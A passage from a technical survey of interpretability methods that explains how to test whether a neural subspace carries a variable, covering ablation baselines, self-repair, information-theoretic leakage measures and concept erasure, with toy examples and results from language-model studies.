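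The check measures the size of an effect, not whether S is the right subspace. In the small network, the directions w and Δ both score exactly 100%, and neither is the s axis. The check also can't be used to settle the dispute over dormant pathways, because both directions at issue in the three-unit network score 100%. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small that Makelov and colleagues supported with independent evidence had a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

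A share of 100% also doesn't prove that the complement is inert, because opposite contributions inside it can cancel. Suppose the output is

z = 2s + 3r₁ − 3r₂,

and all three activations equal the input, +1 or −1. Swapping s changes z by 4, and so does swapping everything, so the measured leakage is zero. But on input +1, changing r₁ alone to −1 moves z from 2 to −4 and flips the answer. Effects can cancel across prompts in the same way, if R helps on some pairs and pushes back on others. Reporting the share for each pair would expose that, but cancellation within a single activation requires separate swaps of different parts of R.

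## Fraction of loss recovered when the rest is ablated or resampled

A swap requires two inputs whose answers differ in a known way, and ordinary text rarely comes in such pairs. Ablation doesn't require pairs, so a researcher can keep the candidate subspace S, remove its complement R, and measure how much the next-token cross-entropy loss rises on ordinary text.

### Three losses and a ratio

The measure compares three runs on the same inputs. Let L_intact be the loss of the unmodified network, L_none the loss when the whole activation at the site is ablated, and L_S the loss when only R is ablated and S keeps its usual value. Then

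fraction recovered = (L_none − L_S) / (L_none − L_intact) = 1 − (L_S − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact).

The second form shows the damage from losing R as a share of the damage from losing everything. The fraction is 1 if losing R does no harm and 0 if keeping S is no better than keeping nothing.

Researchers use this ratio mostly to evaluate sparse autoencoders, by replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and running the network. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) defines the ratio using three forward passes, with an all-zero activation as the baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens. For a linear subspace, the projection h_S replaces the reconstruction.

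Keeping S and removing R tests two of the four claims about a subspace. A high fraction means both that S is enough to sustain the behaviour and that R adds little. But S always has the value that belongs to the current input, so, unlike an interchange, the test doesn't show what the network would do if S took a new value.

The reverse test removes S and keeps R. It measures whether the network needs S, which isn't one of the four claims, but it can also show that R isn't inert in the strict sense. If R alone recovers part of the loss, R influences the output when S is fixed at its ablated value.

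Neither test shows that S carries only the variable, because keeping the whole activation would also recover 100% of the loss. To check whether S carries anything else, researchers remove it and see whether performance on other tasks drops. Feedback from R into S shows up only if the ablation lasts long enough, which matters most in recurrent networks.

### What to put in place of the complement

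Zero ablation assumes that later layers treat zero as the absence of information. This may be false, because activations need not be centred on zero and later layers may rely on the constant part that zeroing removes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason. Compared with mean ablation, more components had to stay in the network to maintain its performance.

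Mean ablation keeps the constant part of R and removes only the variation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared it with zero ablation on Pythia-1B, using a task that required closing nested brackets of several types. They ablated all eight attention heads of the first layer and measured the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one, as a difference in output scores. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered this preference from 3.56 to 1.78, while replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the drop under zero ablation therefore came from removing the part of the output that was the same for every input. However, the mean can be a value that no input produces, for instance if R takes one of two values and the mean lies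 halfway between them.

With resampling, every value of R is natural, but its combination with S may not be. Using resampling therefore means assuming either that S and R vary independently or that the network is robust to a mismatch between them. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing hypotheses about whole networks, also uses resampling.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a contradictory combination that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the removed part contributes. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because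 the average loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. All four replacements delete the same information, so the extra loss under the other three is due to spoofing. Li and Janson also searched for small circuits and ablated everything outside them. With 1,000 connections kept, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The choice of replacement can therefore determine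 whether the complement looks important or nearly irrelevant.

Optimal ablation also assumes that some constant gives the later layers no information about the input. The constant is fitted to the prompts, so if most of them have the same answer, it can supply that answer and make the baseline perform better than a network without information should.

Zeroing and resampling can give different scores for the same subspace, as in a network from the discussion of abnormal combinations. Its output is z = 2s − 3u, where u = max(0, s − r − 1), and s and r both equal the input, +1 or −1. Setting r to zero leaves u at zero on every input, so S recovers 100% of the loss. Resampling r sometimes pairs s = 1 with r = −1, which flips the answer, so S recovers only 70%. By Li and Janson's definition, the missing 30% is entirely due to spoofing.

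### The small network with logistic loss

In the small network, where z = 2s + 0.5r, let m be z multiplied by the correct answer, so that m is positive when the network is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), the cross-entropy for two possible answers. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are the same here, because both activations average zero and zero is also the constant that minimizes the loss. The resampling baseline takes both activations from the same random input.

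| | Zero, mean or optimal | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the intact network | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Loss with only S kept | 0.127 | 0.140 |
| Loss with only R kept | 0.474 | 0.890 |
| Loss with everything ablated | 0.693 | 1.329 |
| Fraction recovered by S | 92% | 95% |
| Fraction recovered by R | 36% | 35% |

Resampling r increases the loss more than setting it to zero, yet it gives S a higher score. The loss increase from replacing r rises from 0.048 to 0.061, but the increase from replacing everything roughly doubles, from 0.614 to 1.250. The network favors no answer when both activations are zero, but when they are resampled it is confidently wrong half the time, which raises the loss much more. Li and Janson's theorem guarantees that optimal ablation gives the smallest loss increase, but the guarantee does not extend to the ratio of two increases.

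Both scores are also well above S's 80% share of the effect on z. The logistic loss flattens as m grows, so the first 2 units of m, which come from s, reduce the loss far more than the last 0.5. This is also why the fractions for S and R add up to 128% under zero ablation. If we doubled both weights, S would still carry 80% of the effect but recover 98% of the loss. The same fraction can therefore correspond to more leakage in a confident model than in an uncertain one.

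### How the baseline changes the score

The same damage looks smaller when the baseline is worse. Suppose a researcher ablates the small network by setting activations to 4, a value that no input produces. With S kept and r at 4, the output is 4 on input +1 and 0 on input −1, so the network favors neither answer on half of its inputs. The damage is nearly six times what it was with r at zero. But with both activations at 4, the output is 10 on every input and the loss is 5.0, so S recovers 94%, compared with 92% when the activations were set to zero.

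For this reason, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that scores based on zero ablation and on mean ablation aren't comparable. It adds that the ratio doesn't show which part of the behaviour remains unexplained. An unexplained 5% could be spread over all tokens or concentrated on the few where the variable matters, and the second would be worse for a claim about that variable. Researchers can avoid the baseline problem by also reporting the loss increase itself, which can be converted into the training compute needed to make up for it.

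The fraction can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Take the network z = 3r − s, with both activations equal to the input. The complement R supports the correct answer and S opposes it. Keeping only R recovers 114% of the loss, because s raises the loss. Keeping only S gives −110%, because the network is then reliably wrong, which gives a higher loss than being undecided. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia-1B when they removed the directions that represent the possible closing brackets from the output of each of the last three MLPs in turn. The preference for the correct bracket rose to between 106% and 109% of its intact value, and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. A score above 100% can therefore be a correct measurement, and it means that the removed part affected the output.

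Ratios computed for single prompts can also be extreme simply because the denominator is close to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a similar ratio in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the share of the model's change in output that a circuit reproduces. For one prompt about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the ratio differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and by about 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's output barely changed. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so the large ratios came from the small denominator. Averaging the losses over all prompts before dividing avoids most of this problem.

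### Components that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, which violates an assumption of the method. Ablating one attention layer during factual recall caused another attention layer to increase its effect, which partly compensated for the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in the later layers of several models on ordinary training text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

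The obvious interpretation is that backup components switch on when they detect a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler explanation, in which the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact network, and ablation removes what they were opposing. They tested four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons along a scale λ, from 1 (the normal value) through 0 (midway between a true statement and its false counterpart) to −1 (the counterpart's value). At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

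E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a is the component's average contribution and γ measures how strongly it responds to the signal. A backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend instead. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, which means that the component opposes the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the measurements at intermediate values well.

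On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation don't control the size of the intervention. Each moves the signal to a different λ, which can vary from prompt to prompt, and so causes a different amount of compensation. The relationship was linear only between −1 and 1, and the 81 components were chosen because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently. However, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

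Compensation can make a complement look less important than it is. Suppose the weight of 0.5 on r in the small network is the net effect of two paths. One adds r to the output, and in the other a later component reads r and subtracts 0.5r. Setting r to zero stops both, so S recovers 92% as before. If we freeze the later component at its normal value, the same ablation leaves z = 1.5 on input +1, and S recovers only 80%. The 92% reflects the change in output when everything downstream recomputes, while the 80% reflects how much the direct path contributes in normal operation.

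At a complete cut, the bias affects only the run with S kept, because ablating everything leaves later layers no information about the input to compensate with. At a partial cut, components that receive information by other paths can also reduce the baseline loss, which shrinks the denominator and may push the fraction down instead.

Redundancy within the complement causes a related error when researchers ablate the complement piece by piece. When Ji and colleagues separately ablated the eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B at one point in its training, the drops in preference added up to only 0.078, while ablating all eight together lowered preference by 2.80.

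### Keeping and removing subspaces in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues also ran both versions of the test on subspaces they had fitted to the variables of a bracket-matching algorithm, which keeps a stack (a list of the brackets still open) and closes the most recent one. They fitted a separate subspace for each of four variables: the current token, its position, the contents of the stack and the answer.

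To test whether these subspaces are enough, they projected the outputs of 24 components onto them and discarded the rest. The model kept 76.3% of its preference for the correct bracket on new strings. Another 64 directions per component, chosen because the discarded activity varied most along them, raised this to 91.9%. The named variables thus leave out a good deal that the model uses, and most of it lies in directions that the hypothesis doesn't describe. (These percentages are shares of the intact preference, which amounts to using a baseline with no preference at all.)

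A comparison with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of largest variance regardless of task, weakens the result further. Keeping 128 of these directions for each MLP and 64 for each attention head preserved 90.3%. A subspace can evidently do well on this test just by containing most of the variation in the activations.

The removal test gives clearer support for the stack subspace. Removing its 24 dimensions from eight early components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. But random directions are a fairly easy comparison because they contain little of the activations' variance. Removing the same number of high-variance directions would have been a harder comparison.

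### Exchanging a subspace between two models

An ablation needs an artificial value for the missing part, but two versions of one model can supply natural values for each other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this to study Qwen3-8B, which can either write out a long chain of reasoning or answer without one. They trained the model by reinforcement learning in the second mode, and its accuracy on 90 competition problems in mathematics rose from 18.9% to 41.1%. They suspected that the model had mostly begun to reuse behaviour from its reasoning mode. (The "leakage" of their title is this spread from one mode to the other, not influence outside a subspace.)

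The experiment used eight directions at each layer that separate the two modes in the original model. While one model generated a response, the other processed the same tokens. The second model's values along these directions replaced the first model's at every position in every layer except the last.

| Subspace exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
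|---|---|---|
| Eight directions separating the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight directions of largest variance (PCA) | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

The right-hand column gives the fraction of the gain recovered, with the original model as the baseline and the trained model as the intact network. Taking S from the trained model and R from the original recovered half of the gain with an eight-dimensional subspace. Doubling the subspace to 16 dimensions raised this to 60%, so some of the missing gain lay in the next eight directions.

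If the effects of S and R simply added up, S would transfer as much of the gain as its removal destroys. The gap between 50% and 75% suggests that they interact, for example because the original model's complement can't make full use of the new values. The gap may also be partly noise, since each condition has only 180 responses, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points in accuracy, or roughly 15% of the gain. The differences from the PCA subspace are more informative than either percentage alone, because Zhu and colleagues chose the comparison for the removal test before they saw any results on these problems.

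### Double dissociation

If removing S impairs a task, the damage might be general, so the impairment doesn't show that S is specific to that task. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* applies this standard to subspaces. In its networks that decide about either motion or colour, removing the 15-dimensional motion subspace impaired almost only motion decisions, and removing a matching colour subspace impaired almost only colour decisions.

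Another analysis of these networks also ablated the dimensions in neither subspace. The figures are average accuracies over the networks, and guessing would give about 50%.

| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining dimensions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Removing either task's subspace reduces accuracy on that task almost to chance, so both subspaces are necessary. But each task also loses about 40% of its accuracy above chance when the remaining dimensions are removed. The two subspaces are therefore specific to their tasks but don't screen off the rest of the network, so a double dissociation doesn't establish that the remaining dimensions are inert.

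Two controls make it unlikely that the separation came only from the flexibility of the linear map used to learn the subspaces. On an index that rises with damage to the intended task and falls with damage to the other, the learned maps scored 0.261, maps trained on shuffled labels scored 0.010, and random maps of equal flexibility scored less than 0.001. The map had to be oblique. Perpendicular subspaces gave almost no dissociation in these networks, so a test that defines R as the orthogonal complement of S would have missed it.

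### Feedback in recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so anything the complement writes into S at one step is part of S at the next. Suppose s starts at 1, r stays at −1, each step adds 0.3r to s, and the answer is the sign of s after five steps. The intact network ends at s = −0.5 and answers −1. Setting r to zero at any one step gives s = −0.2, which leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tested each step separately would conclude that r has no effect on the answer. Setting r to zero at all five steps leaves s at 1 and flips the answer. The motion and colour experiment avoids this error by ablating at every time step, but its result combines a subspace's direct influence with its feedback.

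A small change to a network's dynamics can greatly affect its output if it acts at the right moment. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues trained networks of 100 units to accumulate one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. They rebuilt the recurrent weight matrix from a limited number of its dimensions. When they added dimensions in order of their size in the matrix, one network needed 88 to perform about as well as before, and the error sometimes jumped when a dimension was added. With 60 dimensions, for example, the activity closely followed its original path. The 61st changed the dynamics noticeably only in the region where trials begin, but this sent the activity for one of the two choices to the wrong endpoint, and nothing later in the trial corrected it.

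The final error is therefore a poor guide to how much a single dimension matters. Krause and colleagues instead looked for "operative dimensions", the directions whose removal from the weights most changes the network's next state. They searched at more than 100 points along the paths the activity normally follows and combined the results. On average, 15 of these dimensions were enough to match the original performance. The search has to cover those paths, since dimensions found at random points worked much worse. But keeping only the first few dimensions often increased the error, because they mattered mainly late in a trial and couldn't sustain the activity needed earlier. So the fraction recovered can fall as S grows, and a low score for a small S doesn't prove that its dimensions are unimportant.

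Recurrent models fitted to neural recordings suggest that brains may depend on similar feedback. When mice must remember a choice for a short delay, one dimension of activity in the motor cortex strongly predicts their decision. In the fitted model, perturbing this dimension has little effect on the choice, but perturbing the residual dimensions, which account for little of the variance, reliably changes it. The residual activity drives a brief amplification that spreads over about ten dimensions before the model settles into a stable state for one of the choices. On error trials, activity also deviates mainly along residual dimensions. Only the model was perturbed, not the animals, but the results show how a dimension can predict a decision almost perfectly while activity outside it determines the decision.

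## Information about the variable that remains outside the subspace

Swaps and ablations show what a network does when part of an activation changes. Researchers can also measure how much information the complement R contains about the variable without changing the activations. If a classifier can predict the subject's number from R, S is not the only part of the activation that contains this information, even if removing R does not hurt the network's performance.

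### Two measures of the remaining information

Let C be the variable, for example singular or plural. Its entropy,

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The entropy is 1 bit if both values are equally common and 0.88 bits if one occurs 70% of the time. The conditional entropy H(C|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R, and mutual information is the reduction:

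I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R).

It is zero exactly when C and R are independent, and it equals H(C) when R determines C.

A researcher who cares about the output Y can use the conditional mutual information instead:

I(Y;R|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|S,R).

This quantity measures how much R improves a prediction of Y once S is known. It is zero exactly when S screens off R from Y in Reichenbach's observational sense. *Generative Residual Factorization* (2026) uses the same identity to split uncertainty about the next step of a sequence into a part that better knowledge of a hidden variable could remove and a part that would remain.

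At a complete cut, the output of a deterministic network is a function of s and r. Knowing both leaves no uncertainty, so H(Y|S,R) = 0 and

I(Y;R|S) = H(Y|S).

The measure therefore depends on how often r varies in the sample while s stays the same. In the small network, where z = 2s + 0.5r and s always equals r, H(z|S) is 0 bits, and it would still be 0 if the weight on r were 500. If we add inputs on which r has the opposite sign to s, H(z|S) rises to 0.08 bits when they make up 1% of the inputs at each value of s, 0.47 bits at 10%, and 1 bit at 50%, although the network has not changed. Reducing the weight on r to 0.0001 would not lower any of these figures, because entropy depends on whether outputs differ, not on how much. If Y is the sign of z, H(Y|S) is 0 at all of these percentages, because a weight of 0.5 on r is too small to change the sign.

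### Correlation between the two parts

I(C;R) has a different problem. In Guerner and colleagues' two-verb example, each verb occurs in only one form, with "goes" making up 70% of the verbs and "walk" the other 30%. The direction that encodes number is the correct S by construction, but the verb's identity also reveals the number, so I(C;R) is 0.88 bits, the entire entropy of C. Reducing it to zero requires deleting the verb's identity as well. Choosing the subspace with the lowest I(C;R) would therefore rule out the correct one.

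Their remedy is to break the correlation by drawing s from one context and r from another:

q(s, r) = p(s) · p(r).

The model then computes its next-word probabilities from the combined activation, and C is the number of the word it produces. I_q denotes mutual information under this distribution. Because r is now independent of s, C can depend on r only through the network's response to r. So I_q(C;R), although measured in bits, is more like resampling than like an ordinary measure of correlation.

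Guerner and colleagues use this distribution to turn their four properties of a good concept subspace into exact criteria. Let X be the next word. Each of the following quantities should be below a chosen tolerance:

- Erasure: I_q(C;R), the information about C in the complement.
- Encapsulation: I_q(C;S,R) − I_q(C;S), the information about C that is lost by keeping only S.
- Containment: I_q(X;S|C), what S reveals about the next word beyond the value of C.
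- Stability: I_q(X;S,R|C) − I_q(X;R|C), the other information about the next word that is lost by keeping only R.

For their experiments, they convert these into ratios for which 1 is ideal. The erasure ratio is 1 − I_q(C;R)/I(C;S,R), and the encapsulation ratio is I_q(C;S)/I(C;S,R). The containment ratio is 1 − I_q(X;S|C)/I(X;S,R|C), and the stability ratio is I_q(X;R|C)/I(X;S,R|C). The denominators use ordinary activations rather than independent draws. A "correlational" erasure ratio, 1 − I(C;R)/I(C;S,R), uses ordinary activations throughout.

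### Results in language models

Guerner and colleagues tested verb number in GPT-2 large and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and adjective gender in a French GPT-2. They also tested sentiment about the ambiance, food, noise and service in restaurant reviews, adding a prompt such as "The food was" so that the next word would express an opinion. They took the activations from the final representation that the model uses to predict the next word. Optimising the four criteria directly would have taken too much computation, so they used LEACE, a method for removing linear information, to find a one-dimensional S for each concept.

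| Concept and model | Erasure | Correlational erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Adjective gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mean over all concepts and models | 0.64 | – | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The sentiment results varied widely, with erasure ratios from 0.29 to 0.84 and encapsulation ratios from 0.09 to 0.97. For these concepts, correlational erasure was usually much lower than erasure under independent draws (0.27 compared with 0.74 in one case). In such cases, much of the information about sentiment that R seemed to contain came from correlation with other features that had little influence on the model's choice of word.

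Despite these imperfect ratios, setting the number direction to singular or plural made both models prefer the corresponding verb form almost as reliably as they originally chose the correct one. Guerner and colleagues conclude that a subspace can be good enough to control a concept without separating it cleanly from everything else. They couldn't tell whether the ratios were imperfect because correlated features distorted LEACE's result or because number is encoded nonlinearly.

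### Information that neither part holds alone

Guerner and colleagues also state that the information in the two parts adds up to the whole: I_q(C;S,R) = I_q(C;S) + I_q(C;R). Their proof assumes that erasure and encapsulation already hold almost perfectly. S then contains almost all the information about C and R almost none, so the equation is trivially true. The equation can fail for subspaces that don't meet these conditions.

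The exclusive-or function shows how misleading the erasure ratio can be on its own. Let s and r be independent and equally often +1 or −1, and let C be +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Knowing only s or only r doesn't help predict C, so I(C;S) and I(C;R) are both 0. Together they determine C, so I(C;S,R) is 1 bit. The erasure ratio is 100%, even though changing r always changes C. The encapsulation ratio is 0%, so erasure should never be reported without it.

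The rule that always holds is

I(C;S,R) = I(C;S) + I(C;R|S).

If s and r are independent, the last term is at least as large as I(C;R), so the separate amounts can add up to less than the whole but never more. If s and r are copies, the separate amounts can add up to double the whole, because the sum counts the same information twice.

Guerner and colleagues report this sum as a share of I(C;S,R), and their figures don't support additivity. The share is 0.74 and 0.78 for verb number, but 0.25 for one of the sentiment concepts and 1.21 for another. An interaction like exclusive-or could explain a low value but not 1.21, because the sum can't exceed I(C;S,R) under independent draws. The likely reason for 1.21 is that the numerator and denominator come from different distributions, though estimation error could also contribute.

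### The small network in bits

This calculation requires a random answer from the small network, because a language model's next word is also random given its activation. The answer C is +1 with probability σ(z), the sigmoid of the output z, and −1 otherwise. On input +1, z is 2.5, so C is +1 with probability 0.92.

| Information about C, in bits | Ordinary inputs | s and r drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
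| In S alone | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| In R alone | 0.61 | 0.008 |
| In S and R together | 0.61 | 0.46 |

On ordinary inputs r always equals s and predicts C equally well, so the correlational erasure ratio is 0%. When r and s are drawn independently, s is +1 in half of the cases where r = +1 and −1 in the other half. C is +1 with probability 0.92 when s = +1 and 0.18 when s = −1. Given r = +1, C is therefore +1 with probability 0.55, which is barely better than chance, so the counterfactual erasure ratio is about 99%.

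That figure understates R's influence, since 20% of the total effect on z goes through r. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability, so weak influences contribute very little to it. Averaging over s also hides some of the influence. Once s is known, r adds 0.019 bits of information about z, more than twice what it provides alone.

The encapsulation ratio is 0.44/0.61, or about 73%. Most of the shortfall arises because z is only 1.5 or −1.5 when s and r disagree, which leaves the network less certain of its answer than on any real input. Both activations together therefore provide only 0.46 bits, and S alone provides 96% of that. So the average encapsulation of 0.50 in language models doesn't imply that half of the information lies outside S.

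### What a classifier can extract

One can calculate every probability in the small network, but in a language model even an exact value of I(C;R) would be of little use. Different prompts rarely produce the same activation, and a complement with thousands of dimensions will usually still distinguish them. Someone with unlimited computing power could then identify the prompt from r and work out C from the prompt. By this measure, almost every complement contains all the information about the variable.

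Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with encryption. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decipher it. They propose measuring only what a chosen family V of predictors can use. Let H_V(C|R) be the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any member of V achieves when it predicts C from R, and let H_V(C) be the lowest loss it achieves without R. The V-information is

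I_V(R→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with Gaussian errors, it is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the usable counterpart of I(Y;R|S), which measures how much R helps a predictor that already has S.

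V-information is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple family, the error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Estimators of ordinary mutual information have no comparable guarantee in high dimensions. One popular estimator cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

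If a probe predicts C from R on new prompts, R contains information about C, but if the probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. For this reason, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how networks suppress unwanted features, treats its own probes as restricted attacks, which can't prove that information is gone.

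Unlike ordinary mutual information, V-information can also increase as the network processes an activation. A later layer may turn information that no linear probe could find into a form that a linear probe can easily decode. A complement that passes a linear test at one layer may therefore fail it at the next.

### Linear erasure and what it leaves

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) gives an exact guarantee against linear probes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of C can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of C. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss when the loss is convex. If the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical,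 so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

To equalise the averages, LEACE applies the map

h ↦ h − W⁺ Π W (h − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, Π projects onto the directions that covary with C, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all affine maps that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average. It is generally an oblique projection, so the part it removes need not be perpendicular to the part it leaves.

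LEACE can't distinguish the copy of a variable that a network uses from one that is merely correlated with it. In the small network, it would remove the diagonal along which s and r vary together, setting both to zero. It also leaves nonlinear information about the variable. In the exclusive-or example, the average of (s, r) is (0, 0) for both values of C, so LEACE changes nothing, and a small nonlinear classifier could still predict C perfectly.

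Information that a linear probe misses on the full data can also be linearly readable within a subgroup. In the exclusive-or example, r equals C when s = +1, so a linear probe succeeds on those inputs alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this conditional attribute leakage and analyses it when the subgroups are the classes of a later task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for it by training a separate probe for each task class, and found that low linear leakage over the whole dataset did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

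Sentiment in language models appears to behave this way. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative versions pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But removing this shared direction left between 83% and 91% of the length of the typical individual difference. The remainder varied consistently with tone and audience, so it wasn't noise. The complement's average activation therefore still differs between positive and negative texts within at least some tones, even though the differences largely cancel over all of them. A probe trained on formal texts alone might then find sentiment that a probe trained on the mixture would miss.

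Experiments on erasing a single direction have had very different results. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studied how three models choose between "a" and "an". After one direction was removed from the token embeddings, linear and nonlinear probes both stayed near chance, so the information seems to lie only in that direction. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase the direction that encodes an object's spatial extent. A new linear probe at the same site had an R² of about zero, compared with 0.90 before the erasure. But within one attention sub-layer, spatial extent was nearly as easy to decode as it would have been without the erasure. The network could evidently rebuild the linear representation from the information LEACE had left.

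### The limits of perfect erasure

Could a better method remove every trace and keep everything else? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that this depends on the data. If Z is any function of the activation h that contains no information about C, then

I(Z;h) ≤ H(h|C).

A perfect eraser can keep at most the information in the activation that C doesn't already provide. In the example of "goes" and "walk", the grammatical number determines the verb, so perfect erasure has to destroy all the information in the activation.

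The same work bounds the trade-off when some leakage is acceptable. For an eraser that keeps u bits about the activation, the smallest possible leakage lies between u − H(h|C), or zero if that is negative, and u · I(C;h)/H(h). Suppose "go", "goes", "walk" and "walks" are equally common and each has its own activation. The activation then contains 2 bits, one of which is grammatical number. An eraser can keep 1 bit without any leakage. If it keeps 1.5 bits, the smallest possible leakage is between 0.5 and 0.75 bits.

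These results assume a finite set of activations, each of which occurs with only one value of C. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the theory to continuous activations, where the ideal eraser uses a separate reversible function for each class to map them all onto the same distribution. To choose the function, the eraser has to predict the class from the activation. If the classes overlap, some predictions are wrong, and the distributions can't match exactly.

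In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use a different method to approach the same limit. They train an encoder to compress the activation into a code Z that is independent of C, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from Z and C. If the reconstruction is perfect and the independence exact, Z keeps exactly H(h|C) bits. This requires that C be independent of everything else the activation encodes. Training on finite data guarantees neither perfect reconstruction nor exact independence, so they also erased gender from representations of short biographies and measured how well classifiers could then predict gender and profession, which had 28 classes. The last column gives the range for two versions of Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, at similar levels of leakage.

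| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy with Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The gender accuracy for BERT is close to chance. For Llama some information is still accessible, at least at this setting of the trade-off.

These erasers transform the whole activation, whereas a subspace hypothesis allows only a projection. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learned projections that hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the projection kept fewer dimensions, which means that the complement of S held less recoverable information about it as S grew. But more powerful erasers aren't always better. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), all the quadratic erasure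 methods sometimes backfired, while LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

### Controls for erasure experiments

To rule out general damage, researchers usually compare an erasure with the removal of a random direction, but Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows that this comparison can be too lenient. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the models also used the hint when they explained their answers.

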